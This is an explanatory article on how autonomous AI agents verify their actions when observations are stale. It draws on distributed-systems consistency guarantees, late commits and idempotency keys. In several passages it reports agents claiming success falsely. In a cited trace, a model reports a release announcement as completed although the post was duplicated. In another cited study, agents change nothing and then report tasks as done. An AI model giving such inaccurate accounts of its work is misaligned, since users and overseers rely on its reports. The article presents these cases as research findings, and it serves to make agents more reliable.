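# Stale observations and action verification in autonomous agents

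## How an agent learns what its action did

An autonomous agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that repeatedly observes an environment, chooses an action and carries it out. The environment may be a folder of source code, a web page or a company's billing system. Action verification means checking whether an action had the intended result. This is difficult when the action happens on somebody else's computer, because the agent cannot inspect that computer directly and depends on messages that can be late, missing or out of date. A stale observation describes an earlier state of the environment instead of the current one.

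Coding agents show the loop in its simplest form. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a text answer or a tool call, such as a command to run. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the model's input and queries the model again. Anthropic gives an example from its own agent software, in which a user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then reports in a sentence that the bug is fixed, and the loop ends.

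Two features of this loop cause most of the trouble later on. First, the model works only from text that the harness has put in its input, and that text stays the same when the files or accounts it describes change. Second, the loop stops when the model produces a message without a tool call. At that point, Bolin writes, "From the agent's perspective, its work is complete". The loop does not check that message against the environment before stopping. In Anthropic's example, the second test run provided that check, but only because the model chose to run the tests again.

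### The effect, the acknowledgement and the read-back

When an agent uses a tool to charge a customer's card, the effect is the new charge in the payment service's records. The acknowledgement is the service's report to the caller that it carried out the request. The read-back is a separate query the agent makes afterwards to check whether the charge exists, such as a request for a list of the customer's charges. On a single computer the three nearly always agree, which is why people treat them as one thing. When a program saves a file, it gets an answer at once, and opening the file shows the new contents.

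An acknowledgement belongs to one particular request and normally includes the identifier of the record that the request created. A read-back shows the state of the records but may not show which request produced it. If an agent has sent two requests and finds one charge on the list, either request may have created it.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) describe a tool call by its action, its response r, the state of the world S before the call and the state S′ after it. A tool is atomic if r faithfully encodes the change from S to S′, so that every call visibly succeeds or fails. They argue that most agent frameworks treat every tool as atomic. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test suite for general-purpose agents, uses an environment where a hidden variable determines whether a given operation took effect, and the agent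 sees only what its tools return.

The simplest way for an action's outcome to differ from what the caller is told is a lost acknowledgement. The service makes the charge, but the response is lost or arrives after the caller has stopped waiting. The caller would have received the same timeout if the request had never reached the service, so it can't tell whether the charge was made. gRPC, a widely used framework for calls between programs, has an error code for calls that overrun their deadline. According to gRPC's *Status Codes*, a caller can get that error even when the operation completed successfully. gRPC's advice on deadlines explains that client and server each decide for themselves whether a call succeeded, and their conclusions may not match. An explicit error message can be just as uninformative. Stripe, the payments company, tells developers in *Advanced error handling* to treat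 a 500 response, the web's general code for a server fault, as indeterminate, because the operation may have had side effects anyway.

A read-back can miss a charge that exists because the query runs against a copy or an index that has not caught up, a delay called visibility lag. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) models this in the simulated services of its LIMBO experiment, where a read at time t shows only the effects that happened before t − λ, and λ is the lag. Stripe's guide to *Search* warns against searching for a charge immediately after making it, since new data normally becomes searchable in under a minute but can take longer during an outage. Stripe's list calls do not have this delay. At the subscription-billing company Chargebee, lists may lag, but a request for a single record returns its current state, as Chargebee's *Read consistency* explains. An up-to-date read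 from Chargebee therefore requires the record's identifier, which an agent often lacks if it lost the acknowledgement.

A late commit looks the same to the agent, but in this case the request is still in a queue or in transit when the caller gives up on it, and it takes effect afterwards. An empty list read before then is correct, so a faster or fresher read would not help.

In redelivery, the transport between client and service delivers one request twice and the service carries it out twice, but the caller receives an ordinary success message. An agent that checks only after errors therefore will not look for the duplicate.

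A batch can also stop halfway. In LIMBO, a call that inserts several rows into a database can time out after inserting the first half. Repeating the whole call then duplicates those rows, and giving up leaves the rest missing. Mansoor and colleagues add that a service may return a success code for a partial result, so their invoice checks cover the invoice number and the amount as well as whether a row exists.

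Finally, another program or a person may edit the record after the agent has read it, so the agent's next action relies on an outdated reading. A screen can also change without anyone else acting on it. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its display, calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the agent looked at but is no longer valid on the screen where it lands. Changes by others can also make a read-back misleading, since a colleague's charge on the list looks much like the agent's own.

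### Four charges from one instruction

These failures do the most damage in combination, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a user tells an agent to charge a customer once. Every request reaches the payment service, and the charge takes effect 0.4 seconds later, but the network loses every response, so each call times out after 30 seconds. The service's list of charges runs 120 seconds behind. The agent reads the list five seconds after each timeout. If the list is empty, it waits five more seconds and sends the request again. All times below are in seconds from the first request.

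| Request sent | Charge takes effect | Call times out | Agent reads the list | List covers effects before | Charges on the list | Charges that exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 30 | 35 | −85 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 | 40.4 | 70 | 75 | −45 | 0 | 2 |
| 80 | 80.4 | 110 | 115 | −5 | 0 | 3 |
| 120 | 120.4 | 150 | 155 | 35 | 1 | 4 |

At 155 seconds the agent finds exactly one charge, which is what the user asked for, and reports success, but the customer has paid four times. The list won't show all four charges until 240.4 seconds have passed, and by then the agent's loop has ended.

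The run contains three errors. The agent fell into a retry loop because each empty list looked like a failed charge. It produced duplicate side effects by making three more charges than the task required, and a later refund would not change that count because the customer did pay them. It also falsely reported success. The agent was fairly careful throughout, since it always checked before retrying and stopped as soon as the check gave the expected result.

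Whatever the lag, the first list that is not empty shows a reassuring total of exactly one charge, because the agent's readings and its charges are both 40 seconds apart. If one reading is just too early to show the charge from time 0, the next reading, 40 seconds later, shows that charge but not the one made at 40 seconds. The lag determines only how many charges exist when that list appears. With a lag under 34.6 seconds, the agent stops after one charge. With a lag of 60 seconds, it stops after two, and each further 40 seconds of lag adds another.

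An agent that had sent a single request and then waited would have read the same list at 155 seconds, except perhaps for details such as the time of the charge. If the list includes creation times, the entry is dated 0.4 seconds, two minutes before the request that the agent would naturally assume had created it. That mismatch could easily lead the agent to suspect that its other requests also went through. An agent that only counts entries will miss it.

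The duplicate charges required both faults. If the responses had arrived, the first would have confirmed the charge, and if the list had been current, the reading at 35 seconds would have shown it. Under these conditions, an agent checking Stripe's list calls, which do not lag, would charge the customer only once, while an agent using the search function, with a lag of about a minute, would charge twice. An idempotency key, a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request, would also have prevented the duplicates.

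Real models given such tasks produce similar runs, though the cause can differ. In one of Li's traces, the model Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on two social platforms in a simulated environment. Its LinkedIn post timed out. The agent listed the recent posts, did not find it, posted again, listed the posts once more, opened a ticket, sent a summary email and reported the task as completed. The original request then took effect, 90 seconds after the agent had sent it, and the announcement appeared twice. The simulated LinkedIn listing had no lag, so both readings were correct when the agent made them. The agent's report was false because the first post committed late.

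### Stale, wrong and missing observations

Researchers and engineers often use the same name for quite different failures. A stale observation was once true but no longer is. A wrong observation was never true, such as an error message for a charge that went through, if the message is taken to mean that nothing happened. A missing observation never arrived, for example because a response was lost. It is a separate failure when the agent never checks what its action did.

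*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes part of this distinction in an experiment. An agent performs household tasks in a text-based simulation, and at a chosen point the harness changes the text the agent sees without changing the simulated household. A clean observation gives the current information, a stale one repeats what the agent saw one or two actions earlier, and a missing one is a fixed message that the observation is unavailable. In the four-charge run, every response is missing, and the reading at 155 seconds is stale because it shows the records as they stood at 35 seconds.

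A single reading can combine stale and current information. Stripe's search function selects payments by a stored copy of their status, which may be out of date, but returns their current details, so a search for payments that still await collection can return some that have already succeeded. A screenshot can accurately show the screen at one moment and still mislead an agent that takes it for the final result of an action. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* calls an observation premature if the agent takes it before the screen has settled after an action.

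Waiting can fix a stale reading, but an agent needs a second source to check a wrong error message, and a way to ask again without repeating the action when a response is missing. None of these remedies helps an agent that does not check the result. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied runs in which agents reported a finished task while the database showed otherwise. In one of the test suites, AppWorld, which simulates personal apps such as email and payments, agents read the state of the apps, changed nothing and then reported success. Lag or a lost response is not needed to explain these reports, because the agents had made no changes to observe.

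*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) uses "stale observation" in an unrelated sense, for any tool output older than a set number of turns, whether or not the world has changed since.

How well anyone can tell these cases apart depends on the kind of evidence. Theoretical results show what an agent could establish from the messages it receives, however capable it is. In controlled experiments, researchers introduce a known fault, such as a lost response, and compare how agents behave with and without it. In security tests, someone deliberately changes the environment between an agent's observation and its action. Recorded runs are logs of agents at work, which researchers later compare with the final state of the environment, often without a record of why the two differ. Measurements of deployed systems show how long real services lag and how often they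 return old data, but usually involve no agent. Incident reports are operators' accounts of particular failures, and they become public only when someone notices the failure and chooses to write it up.

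## Consistency guarantees as requirements on an agent's feedback

In the four-charge run, the network lost the responses and the service returned an out-of-date list. Database designers have worked on out-of-date reads since the late 1970s. They describe a service by its consistency guarantee, which specifies the earlier writes that a read must reflect. An agent learns what it has done largely by reading, so a read's guarantee determines what the agent can safely conclude from it.

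### Why copies of the same data disagree

A large online service keeps several copies of each record on different machines, so the record survives if one machine fails and customers can read from a nearby copy. That can be 100 times faster than reading from a distant one, according to *Replicated Data Consistency Explained Through Baseball* (Terry, 2013). A write reaches some copies before others, and until it reaches them all, two people who read the same record can get different answers. *Eventually Consistent* (Vogels, 2009) calls this period the inconsistency window. It is a common source of visibility lag for agents.

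Vogels, writing as Amazon's chief technology officer, gives a rule for avoiding stale reads. Let N be the number of copies, W the number that must confirm a write for it to complete, and R the number that each read consults. If W + R > N, every read consults at least one copy that has the latest completed write. With two copies, W = 2 and R = 1 are enough, but if W = 1 and R = 1, a read can go to the copy that doesn't have the write yet. Microsoft's *Consistency levels* explains that Cosmos DB, the company's database, keeps four copies in each region, writes to three of them and, at its two strictest settings, reads from two.

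The rule makes the service more likely to become unavailable. If every write must reach all three copies (W = 3), one broken machine blocks all writes. A network fault can also split the copies into groups that cannot reach each other. The service must then either refuse some requests or risk returning old data. Vogels reports that Amazon's shopping cart keeps accepting items during such a fault and merges the versions of the cart afterwards. Until then, an agent that added an item on one side of the split and read the cart on the other would not find the item.

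### Linearizability

Herlihy and Wing's *Linearizability* (1990) defines the strictest guarantee discussed here. It describes an execution as a history, a list of events in time order. Each operation has an invocation, when a process asks for it, and a response, though some operations may still lack a response when the history ends. One operation precedes another if its response comes before the other's invocation.

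A history is linearizable if one can add responses for any number of these unfinished operations, discard the rest, and arrange the remaining operations in a single sequence that meets three conditions. Every process gets the same results as in the real history, the results are correct for one copy that handles one operation at a time, and any operation that preceded another still comes before it. Informally, each operation seems to happen at a single instant between its invocation and response.

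Without linearizability, an agent can act on a permission that no longer exists. Suppose a manager withdraws approval for a refund and the system confirms the withdrawal. A minute later, an agent reads an old copy of the approval and pays the refund. Linearizability rules this out because the withdrawal finished before the agent's read began.

Linearizability also covers operations whose acknowledgement is lost. Suppose an agent requests a charge, receives no response and then gets an empty list of charges. The history is linearizable whether the charge never happened or happened after the list. An empty list from a linearizable service therefore proves only that the charge had not happened by the time the service answered, and it may still happen later. The service need not wait for the charge to finish before answering, because Herlihy and Wing proved that linearizability never requires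 an operation to wait for an unfinished one, as long as the operation that would wait is defined for every state of the data.

Herlihy and Wing also proved that if each object in a system is linearizable, the whole system is. So if one company's billing system and another company's ticket system are each linearizable, an agent that uses both gets a consistent order of events across them, without the companies having to coordinate. But a search index beside a linearizable database is a separate copy, so its results can still lag.

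Linearizability also applies only to single operations, while an agent often reads a value, thinks about it and then writes. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses the term stale generation for cases where another agent changes the value while the model is producing its output, and contrasts this with databases, where a lock or a fixed snapshot is assumed to protect what an operation has read. A fresh read does not remove this check-to-use gap, because the value was correct when the agent read it and changed only afterwards.

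### Eventual consistency and bounded staleness

In Vogels's definition, eventual consistency guarantees only that all reads of an object will eventually return its last value if nobody makes new updates to it. The definition sets no time limit and does not restrict what reads return before then. Terry describes an eventually consistent read as one that may come from a copy with any subset of the earlier writes.

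This allows combinations that never existed. In Terry's example, a baseball game's score is stored as two numbers, one for each team, and currently stands at 2–5. A linearizable read can return only 2–5, while an eventually consistent read can return any of 18 scores. One of these has the visitors leading 2–0, although the home team never trailed. An agent faces the same problem when it reads an order marked as paid and then finds no payment. It may conclude that somebody marked the order by mistake and mark it unpaid.

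Bounded staleness adds a limit on how out of date a read can be. In Terry's version, a read must include every write older than a fixed time T, such as five minutes, and may or may not include newer ones. If T is one inning in the baseball game, the possible scores fall from 18 to three. With this limit, an agent that finds a refund missing from the list can conclude that it had not taken effect as of T before the read. Without the limit, an agent that waits an hour and still finds no refund cannot conclude that the refund failed.

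Cosmos DB lets customers set the staleness limit as a time or as a number of updates to an item, and it slows writes if the copies in another region fall too far behind. The smallest time limit is five seconds for an account in one region and 300 seconds for an account in several. Microsoft says reads at this setting return the newest data available in their own region, so the lag matters mainly to an agent that writes in one region and reads in another.

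### The four session guarantees

A session is the series of reads and writes that one application makes, and a session guarantee is a rule about how they relate to one another. The four standard session guarantees come from Bayou, a storage system that Xerox PARC developed in the 1990s for portable computers that were often offline. Its designers wanted each user to see a database consistent with their own actions, even when they moved between servers whose copies differed.

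Under *read your writes*, every read comes from a copy of the data that includes all of the session's earlier writes. Without this guarantee, an agent can create a support ticket, fail to find it in the list of tickets, conclude that the request failed and create another. *Stickiness and Client-Server Session Guarantees* (Bailis, 2014) describes a similar case in which a user cannot see a new tweet after refreshing the page and so might post it again. Even with the guarantee, an agent may read a different value from the one it wrote, because someone else may have changed the ticket in the meantime.

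*Monotonic reads* guarantees that once a read in a session has reflected a write, every later read in that session comes from a copy that includes the write. Without it, an agent may find a report in a shared folder, look again and find it gone because the second answer came from an older copy. The agent could conclude that a colleague deleted the report, then restore an old version over the current one. The guarantee does not require fresh data, so a session that repeatedly reads the same day-old copy satisfies it.

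*Writes follow reads* protects people and programs outside the session. If a session reads something and then writes, every server must order the new write after the writes reflected in the read, and must not show it without them. Suppose a support agent reads a customer's message on one server and replies on another that has not yet received the message. Without the guarantee, a second agent on that server could see the reply without the message, conclude that the reply belongs to another case, and close the ticket.

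*Monotonic writes* keep a session's writes in order on every server. A coding agent might add a function to a shared library and then change a program to use it. If a server receives the updated program without the updated library, the program fails to build there, and the agent may start debugging correct code. Likewise, if an agent sets a price to 20 and then corrects it to 25, a server that applies the writes in reverse ends up with 20.

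### Enforcing the guarantees with version identifiers

Bayou's scheme depends on labels. The server that first accepts a write gives it a unique identifier, and every server can list the writes it has received. On the client's side, a session manager keeps two sets of identifiers, one for the writes the session has made and one for the writes its reads have reflected. The ticket example shows how the sets work for read your writes:

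1. The agent asks to create a ticket. Server A accepts the write as its seventh, labels it A7 and returns the label with the acknowledgement.
2. The session manager adds A7 to the set of the session's writes.
3. The agent asks for the list of tickets. The manager finds that server B has received A's writes only up to A5, so it does not use B.
4. Server C has received A's writes up to A8. The manager sends the query to C, and the new ticket is on the list.

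If the manager cannot find a suitable server, it reports that it cannot provide the guarantee. The agent then learns that it has no reliable reading, which is much safer than an empty list. The other guarantees use the same two sets at different moments:

| Guarantee | The manager adds identifiers after | The manager checks the server before |
|---|---|---|
| Read your writes | each write | each read |
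| Monotonic reads | each read | each read |
| Writes follow reads | each read | each write |
| Monotonic writes | each write | each write |

The two guarantees about the order of writes also require cooperation from the servers. Each server must place a new write after those it already holds and pass writes to other servers in order.

Long sessions would collect many identifiers, so Bayou replaces each set with a version vector, which stores only the number of the latest write from each server. This works because the servers pass on each other's writes in order, so a server that has A8 also has A1 to A7. A copy is recent enough if its vector is at least as high as the session's in every position.

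Current systems work in much the same way. Cosmos DB returns a session token after every write, and the client sends it with each read as the minimum acceptable version. If one copy is too old, the client tries others in the region, then other regions. Facebook's FlightTracker, presented at the At Scale Conference (2021), puts the details of recent writes into a "Ticket" that accompanies a read to any of several data stores.

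A process that does not hold the identifiers does not get the guarantee. Jepsen's *Read Your Writes* stresses that the guarantee does not extend to operations by different processes. In Cosmos DB, a client that restarts loses its tokens, and its reads are only eventually consistent until it writes again. An agent harness that starts a new client program for every tool call would lose the token each time unless it saved the token and passed it to the next program.

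The same limit applies to agents that work together. *Consistency is the new latency*, an article by AWS, which sells such databases, describes an invented case in which one agent records 500 units in stock on a server in the United States. A second instance in Mumbai reads a copy that is two seconds behind, finds zero units and stops the sale. AWS recommends the SESSION setting for reading one's own writes, but with that setting an agent waits only for writes it sent itself. The Mumbai instance had sent none, so it would have needed the stricter GLOBAL setting, which makes a read wait until the copy has caught up to the moment the read began.

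### When the acknowledgement never arrives

Bayou's session manager gets a write's identifier from the server's response. If server A creates the ticket as A7 but the response is lost, the manager never adds A7 to the session's set of writes. When the agent asks for the list, server B passes the check although it lacks the ticket, and the agent receives an empty list. The manager does not report a problem because the set is empty. The enforcement procedure therefore does not cover writes whose acknowledgements are lost.

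The definition covers more writes than the procedure does. The survey *Consistency in Non-Transactional Distributed Storage Systems* (2015) requires a read to come from a copy that has applied all writes "previously invoked by the same process", including any whose response never came. Taken literally, this would block every later read if the request itself had been lost, because no server would ever apply the write. The client cannot tell whether the request or only the response was lost, so no client could follow the definition exactly.

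The MongoDB database has a similar gap. Its client software normally saves a time marker from the server after each operation, even a failed one, so that later reads can ask for data at least that recent. MongoDB's *Clarify that the operationTime MUST save rule excludes unacknowledged writes* (2026) confirms that the requirement to save the marker does not apply to unacknowledged writes, because the client receives no response containing one.

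The simpler of two ways around the gap is to keep using the server that received the write, since it has its own writes whether or not the client knows their identifiers. But clients often treat a timeout as a sign that a server is down and switch to another one, which loses this protection when they need it.

A more robust method is for the client to choose the identifier before it sends the request. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design in which the service stores the client's identifier in the same transaction as the effect. If the response is lost, the client can look up that identifier or resend the request with it, and either step settles the outcome. A session manager could also add such an identifier to its set before sending the request. In the ticket example, it would then reject server B instead of accepting its empty list.

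Without such an identifier, an agent can check whether its write succeeded by looking for a change in the record's version number. Aerospike, a database company, describes this method for writes to an existing record and warns of two cases where it fails. If someone else has updated the record since, the new version number does not show whose write succeeded, and if the agent's write is still in progress, an unchanged number does not show that the write failed.

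### The four-charge run under each guarantee

Linearizability prevents the second charge, because the agent's first reading must show any charge that took effect before the reading began. Eventual consistency allows the original run with its four charges.

Bounded staleness helps only if the limit is under 34.6 seconds or the agent uses the limit to decide when to read the list. A limit of 120 seconds permits all four charges because the original list's lag was already within it. If the lag came close to 300 seconds, the smallest limit that Cosmos DB offers across several regions, the same agent would make eight charges. An agent that knows the limit is 120 seconds can instead send nothing more and read the list at 150 seconds, 120 seconds after the timeout. That reading covers everything that happened before the timeout, so it shows the charge, but it could miss a charge that commits later.

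The read-your-writes guarantee, as defined, prevents the second charge, but Bayou's procedure for enforcing it does not, because the session manager has no identifier for the first charge. The result is four charges, or one if every read goes to the server that accepted the first request and that server answers from its own copy. If the response to the second request does arrive and the agent checks the list anyway, the list must show both charges as long as the same server accepted both requests, because the second charge's version number also covers the first. The agent can then report the duplicate, but it is too late to prevent it.

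The remaining session guarantees would not prevent the four charges. Monotonic reads would still allow one empty list to follow another. They would matter after 155 seconds, when the agent has seen a charge, because a further check on an older copy could otherwise return an empty list and lead to a fifth request. Writes follow reads and monotonic writes affect the order in which the charges reach other servers, so the customer would still be charged four times.

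Experiments with real models show the same difference between strong and delayed reads. Li examined 947 episodes in which a simulated service lost an acknowledgement and the agent read back before trying again. Agents duplicated the action in 13.4% of episodes with eventually consistent reads and 0.8% with strongly consistent reads. Li's delayed services had a fixed lag that the tool descriptions disclosed, so in Terry's terms they offered bounded staleness. The agents could have waited out the lag, and they would probably have done worse if it had been unknown.

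### What the guarantees cost

Linearizability, which Cosmos DB calls strong consistency, has the highest overhead. According to Microsoft, a strongly consistent write in a multi-region Cosmos DB account takes twice the round-trip time between the two farthest regions plus 10 milliseconds, at the 99th percentile. Strong reads use twice as much of the customer's paid capacity as session reads because they consult two copies instead of one. Microsoft does not offer strong consistency for accounts that accept writes in several regions. Bounded staleness also doubles the capacity that reads use, but it lets writes finish without waiting for distant regions.

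Read your writes is a less demanding guarantee. Session reads in Cosmos DB consult a single copy, and Microsoft describes their speed and availability as comparable to those of eventual consistency. The main drawback appears when servers lose contact. In Bailis's short proof, a client writes to server S, then can reach only server T, which has not received the write. T must either refuse the read or return data without the client's own write. The guarantee can therefore hold during a network split only if the client can keep reaching a server that holds its writes. *A Unified, Practical, and Understandable Model of Non-transactional Consistency Levels* (2024) and *Complete CALM* (2026) reach the same conclusion.

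Both also find that the other three session guarantees can hold on any server during a split. Bailis explains that a system can provide monotonic reads this way by hiding each new write until every server has it. If one server stays out of contact, the write may never become visible to anyone. An agent checking its own work would wait longer to see a charge on such a system than on one that showed what each server had.

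The drawbacks of strong reads matter less to an agent than to a web page that has to load at once. In the four-charge run, the agent waited 30 seconds for each timeout, so an extra fraction of a second for a strong read would hardly have slowed it down. If the service cannot provide a strong read, it returns an error, and an agent can handle an explicit error better than an incorrect empty list. However, the agent usually can't choose, because the service or the developer has already chosen the setting. MongoDB's *Read Isolation, Consistency, and Recency* says that causally consistent sessions keep operations in order, and its example is a deletion followed by a read to verify it, the same check an agent makes when it reads back its own action. Yet that protection is off by default, and MongoDB's *General causality* says that developers often leave it out by mistake.

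For each guarantee, the table shows the outcome of the four-charge run, assuming the 120-second lag wherever the guarantee permits it, and the broader errors that the guarantee prevents or still allows.

| Guarantee | Charges in the run | Agent errors it rules out | Agent errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | 1 | Taking anyone's completed change for missing | Repeating a request that commits late; acting on a value that changes after the read |
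| Bounded staleness | 4; 1 if the limit is under 34.6 seconds or the agent waits it out | Taking a change older than the limit for missing | Taking a newer change for missing; repeating a request that commits late |
| Read your writes | 4; 1 if the agent stays with the server that made the charge | Repeating an acknowledged write that seems missing | Repeating a write after a lost acknowledgement; overlooking other people's changes |
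| Monotonic reads | 4 | Taking a record for deleted because an older copy lacks it | Taking a new record for missing on the first reading |
| Writes follow reads | 4 | Treating a reply as misplaced because the original message has not arrived | Taking one's own write for missing |
| Monotonic writes | 4 | Debugging correct code because an earlier edit has not arrived | Taking one's own write for missing |
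| Eventual consistency | 4, and more with a longer lag | Only errors that would persist after all copies agree | All of the above while copies still differ |

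## What an agent cannot learn by reading back

Current readings would have limited the four-charge run to one charge, but they do not prevent a duplicate charge if the first request is slow to take effect. Suppose the list of charges is always up to date, but the first request waits in a queue and takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sends it. The call times out at 30 seconds, as before, and the agent reads the list at 35 seconds. The list is correctly empty because no charge exists yet. The agent sends the request again at 40 seconds. This time the charge takes effect at 40.4 seconds and the response arrives. The agent checks the list, finds one charge and reports success. The original request then takes effect at 90 seconds and charges the customer a second time.

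No consistency guarantee would have prevented this, because no charge had been written at 35 seconds. The agent needed to know whether its request could still take effect, and a list of charges doesn't show that.

### Outcomes that look the same

*Idempotence Is Not a Medical Condition*, an article for programmers by Helland (2012), explains that until an answer arrives, the sender of a request does not know whether the other side has done the work, will do it later or will never do it. Li formally defines this uncertainty as five possible outcomes: the service may never carry out the request, carry it out but lose the response, carry it out late, carry out part of it, or carry it out more than once. The agent sees only the response and whatever it reads afterwards.

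Two outcomes s and s′ are observation-equivalent for a response o if o is equally likely under both, P(o | s) = P(o | s′), and every read made before the request's effect becomes visible returns the same result under both. A lost request, a lost response and a late commit are observation-equivalent for a timeout, but the agent's uncertainty lasts longer in some cases than in others. If only the response was lost and the list is current, the first read shows the charge. If the commit is late, every read returns the same result as for a lost request until the charge has taken effect and the visibility lag has passed.

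Li proves that this defeats any agent that relies on checking. Take a write that is harmful to repeat and that accepts no idempotency key, and let it time out at time t₀. A policy is any rule that chooses the agent's next action from what it has observed so far. It may read as often as it likes, wait, or choose at random. Suppose that when the request is lost, the policy always completes the task within T seconds of the timeout. Then if the request instead takes effect δ seconds after the timeout, and δ > T + λ, where λ is the visibility lag, the policy always produces a duplicate. The proof compares the two cases:

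1. If the request is lost, only a new request can produce the charge. The policy always completes the task, so it must send the request again by t₀ + T.
2. If the request is late, no read can show its effect before t₀ + δ + λ. Until then, every read returns what it would have returned if the request had been lost.
3. The policy therefore has the same observations in both cases when it reaches the moment of resending, and it sends the request again.
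4. The original request then takes effect too, which makes two charges.

In the example, the timeout comes at 30 seconds, the agent finishes about 11 seconds later, and the original takes effect 60 seconds after the timeout, so the condition holds easily. Li's condition is stricter than necessary. The proof requires only that δ + λ exceed T, so a longer visibility lag exposes the agent to more duplicates. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's intelligence or on how many times it checks.

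An agent can avoid the duplicate by never sending the request again, but then a lost request leaves the customer uncharged. According to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, it is relatively simple to perform an action at most once, by sending one request, or at least once, by repeating the request until a confirmation arrives, but harder to perform it exactly once. Another AWS guide, on software that resumes interrupted work, recommends the at-most-once setting for charging a payment card. An agent can also ask a person who can see the service's queue. The proof does not cover that case, because the person can tell a late request from a lost one.

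A 2016 draft by Nottingham quotes a rule from the HTTP standard that seems to permit what the agent did. Under this rule, software must not automatically repeat a request that is harmful to repeat unless it has "some means to detect that the original request was never applied". An empty list shows only that the service has not carried out the request yet, so it does not meet this condition, though an agent may think it does.

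### Waiting out the delay

The proof does not apply if there is a known limit, Δ, on the time between sending a request and its taking effect. In that case, the agent should wait until Δ + λ after sending and then read. That reading covers everything that took effect within Δ of sending, so if the charge is missing, the request has not taken effect and never will.

In the example, if Δ is 120 seconds and the list is current, the agent reads at 120 seconds and finds the charge made at 90. If the list runs 120 seconds behind, the agent must wait until 240 seconds. An agent that allows for the list's lag but not for the request's delay would read at 150 seconds, 120 seconds after the timeout. It would see the records as they stood at 30 seconds, find nothing and charge the customer again. If a retry also times out, the agent must start a new wait from the time of the retry.

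An old internet standard, IETF's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, contains a version of this rule. TCP, which carries much of the internet's traffic, numbers the data it sends so that the receiver can recognise repeats. A computer that restarts and loses its place in the numbering could reuse numbers that still belong to old data in the network. The standard therefore tells it to send nothing for the maximum lifetime of a piece of data, which it sets at two minutes and describes as "an engineering choice". According to the standard, most current implementations no longer need the pause, partly because restarting often takes longer than that. The two minutes apply only to data crossing the network, so a request that has already reached a service may sit in its queue for longer.

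Li observes that few services document a limit on processing time. Without one, the agent must guess, and LIMBO, Li's simulated test environment, offers a way to see what a guess is worth. In some of its tests, the delay lies between 40 seconds and two hours and follows a log-uniform distribution. This means that equal ratios are equally likely, so a delay is as likely to fall between one and two minutes as between 30 minutes and an hour. The chance that a wait of W seconds after sending covers the delay is

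ln(W/40) / ln(7200/40) = ln(W/40) / ln(180).

A five-minute wait covers ln(7.5)/ln(180) = 2.01/5.19, or 39%, of the delays. An hour's wait covers ln(90)/ln(180) = 4.50/5.19, or 87%. Each doubling of the wait adds about 13 percentage points. Li's experiment drew only about 34 delays from this distribution, so the observed shares differ somewhat from the formula.

These percentages apply only to requests that are late. An empty list doesn't show whether a request is late or lost, so the table also gives the chance that a retry after the wait creates a duplicate, assuming late and lost were equally likely at the start. The waits assume the list is current, so any lag adds to them.

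| Wait after sending | Chance of covering the delay | Share of Li's drawn delays covered | Chance that a retry then duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8% | 12% | 48% |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 50% | 38% |
| 15 minutes | 60% | 62% | 29% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 82% | 12% |

Delays in LIMBO never exceed two hours, so an agent that knew this could wait two hours and be right every time. If real delays have no upper limit, no wait is long enough to guarantee a correct answer. The delay distribution is Li's modelling choice, not evidence of how long requests stay pending at real services.

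### Making a late commit impossible

A service can limit how late a request takes effect by accepting a deadline with each request and refusing to carry it out afterwards. If the charge request in the example had a deadline of 60 seconds, the service would reject it at 90 seconds. The agent could read the list at 60 seconds, plus any lag, and trust an empty result. The service has to check the deadline when it makes the charge, because a request checked only on arrival could wait in a queue past its deadline and still be carried out. The agent also needs to allow a small margin in case its clock and the service's clock disagree. gRPC deadlines do not guarantee that a request won't take effect late.

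The database FoundationDB goes further with its `commit_unknown_result` error, which a client gets when, for example, it loses its connection while saving a group of changes (a transaction). FoundationDB's *Developer Guide* guarantees that by the time the client receives the error, the transaction has either taken effect or never will. The client still doesn't know which, but it can find out with one current reading, so the agent is back in the easy case of a lost response.

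The guarantee does not apply if the client's own time limit expires or the client cancels the operation, and the transaction may still take effect later. FoundationDB rejects transactions that try to commit more than about five seconds after they began, which should limit the delay, but the guide still warns of late commits in these cases and recommends shutting the client down with an error. An agent could easily mistake this kind of error for the one the guarantee covers, since both can look like a timeout, but a check is conclusive only after the one it covers.

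An agent that cancels the original request before sending a new one has to know that the cancellation worked, but the acknowledgement can be lost like any other. If the cancellation arrives before the request, the service may correctly report that it has no such request, then receive the request and carry it out. For cancellation to be safe, the service must store the identifier of the cancelled request and reject the request if it arrives later. The caller has to supply that identifier, as it does with an idempotency key.

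### Idempotency keys

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Helland gives the example of a bank withdrawal. Withdrawing a billion dollars is not idempotent, but processing "withdrawal XYZ for $1 billion if not already processed" is. An idempotency key plays the part of XYZ. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the procedure for the company's older interface, API v1:

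1. The client generates a unique key and sends it with the request.
2. If the key is new, Stripe carries out the request and saves the response under the key.
3. If another request arrives with the same key, Stripe returns the saved response and does not repeat the work.
4. If the repeat has different contents, such as another amount, Stripe returns an error.

If the original request is still running when the repeat arrives, Stripe returns a conflict error and tells developers to wait and retry with the same key. An agent can learn from this error that its request is still in progress, which it can't learn from a list of charges.

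Li's second result gives conditions under which this is enough. If a service carries out the request for each key at most once, returns the original outcome for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped, then sending the request with the same key until an acknowledgement arrives is exactly-once under all five outcomes. Every copy of the request has the same key, including late copies and those the network duplicates, so at most one has an effect. The agent repeats the request until it receives an acknowledgement, so at least one does.

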